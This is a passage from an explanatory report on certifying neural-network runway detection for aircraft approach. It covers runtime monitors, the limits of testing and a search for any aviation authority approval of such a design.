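The main network's task changes during the approach. False detections, such as identifying a motorway as a runway, matter most far out, while missed objects on the runway matter most close in. Forsberg and colleagues suggest loading a differently trained version of the network for the last part of the approach, which would give the certifying authority two networks to consider.

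Testing cannot cover every possible input, because a 512 by 512 pixel colour image with 24 bits per pixel can take $2^{6{,}291{,}456}$ forms, a number with almost 1.9 million digits. Several of the monitors are also neural networks that need training and protection from hardware faults.

The team built only a small part of this design. It judged that implementing it in a real safety-critical system "would be extremely difficult", for both the network's own function and the monitors, and concluded that only the most valuable uses of neural networks would justify the effort. Networks and tools have improved since 2020, but the difficulty came largely from the number of parts and the evidence needed for each, and a more accurate detector removes neither. In July 2026, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, still said that machine learning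 raises questions that existing certification methods were not designed to answer.

### Whether anyone has certified a complete design

A limited search of aviation news and EASA's public papers found no sign that, by September 2026, an aviation authority had certified a complete design of this kind, with a neural network in control under a certified monitor and an automatic safe controller. The search did not cover approvals for cars, trains or machinery, so a certified design may exist in those fields.

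The nearest candidate in aviation was a much more modest AI system that detects other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager said the system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service. A news search found no report that it had been. Approval of a traffic detector would not show that EASA accepts a neural controller whose safety depends on the system around it.
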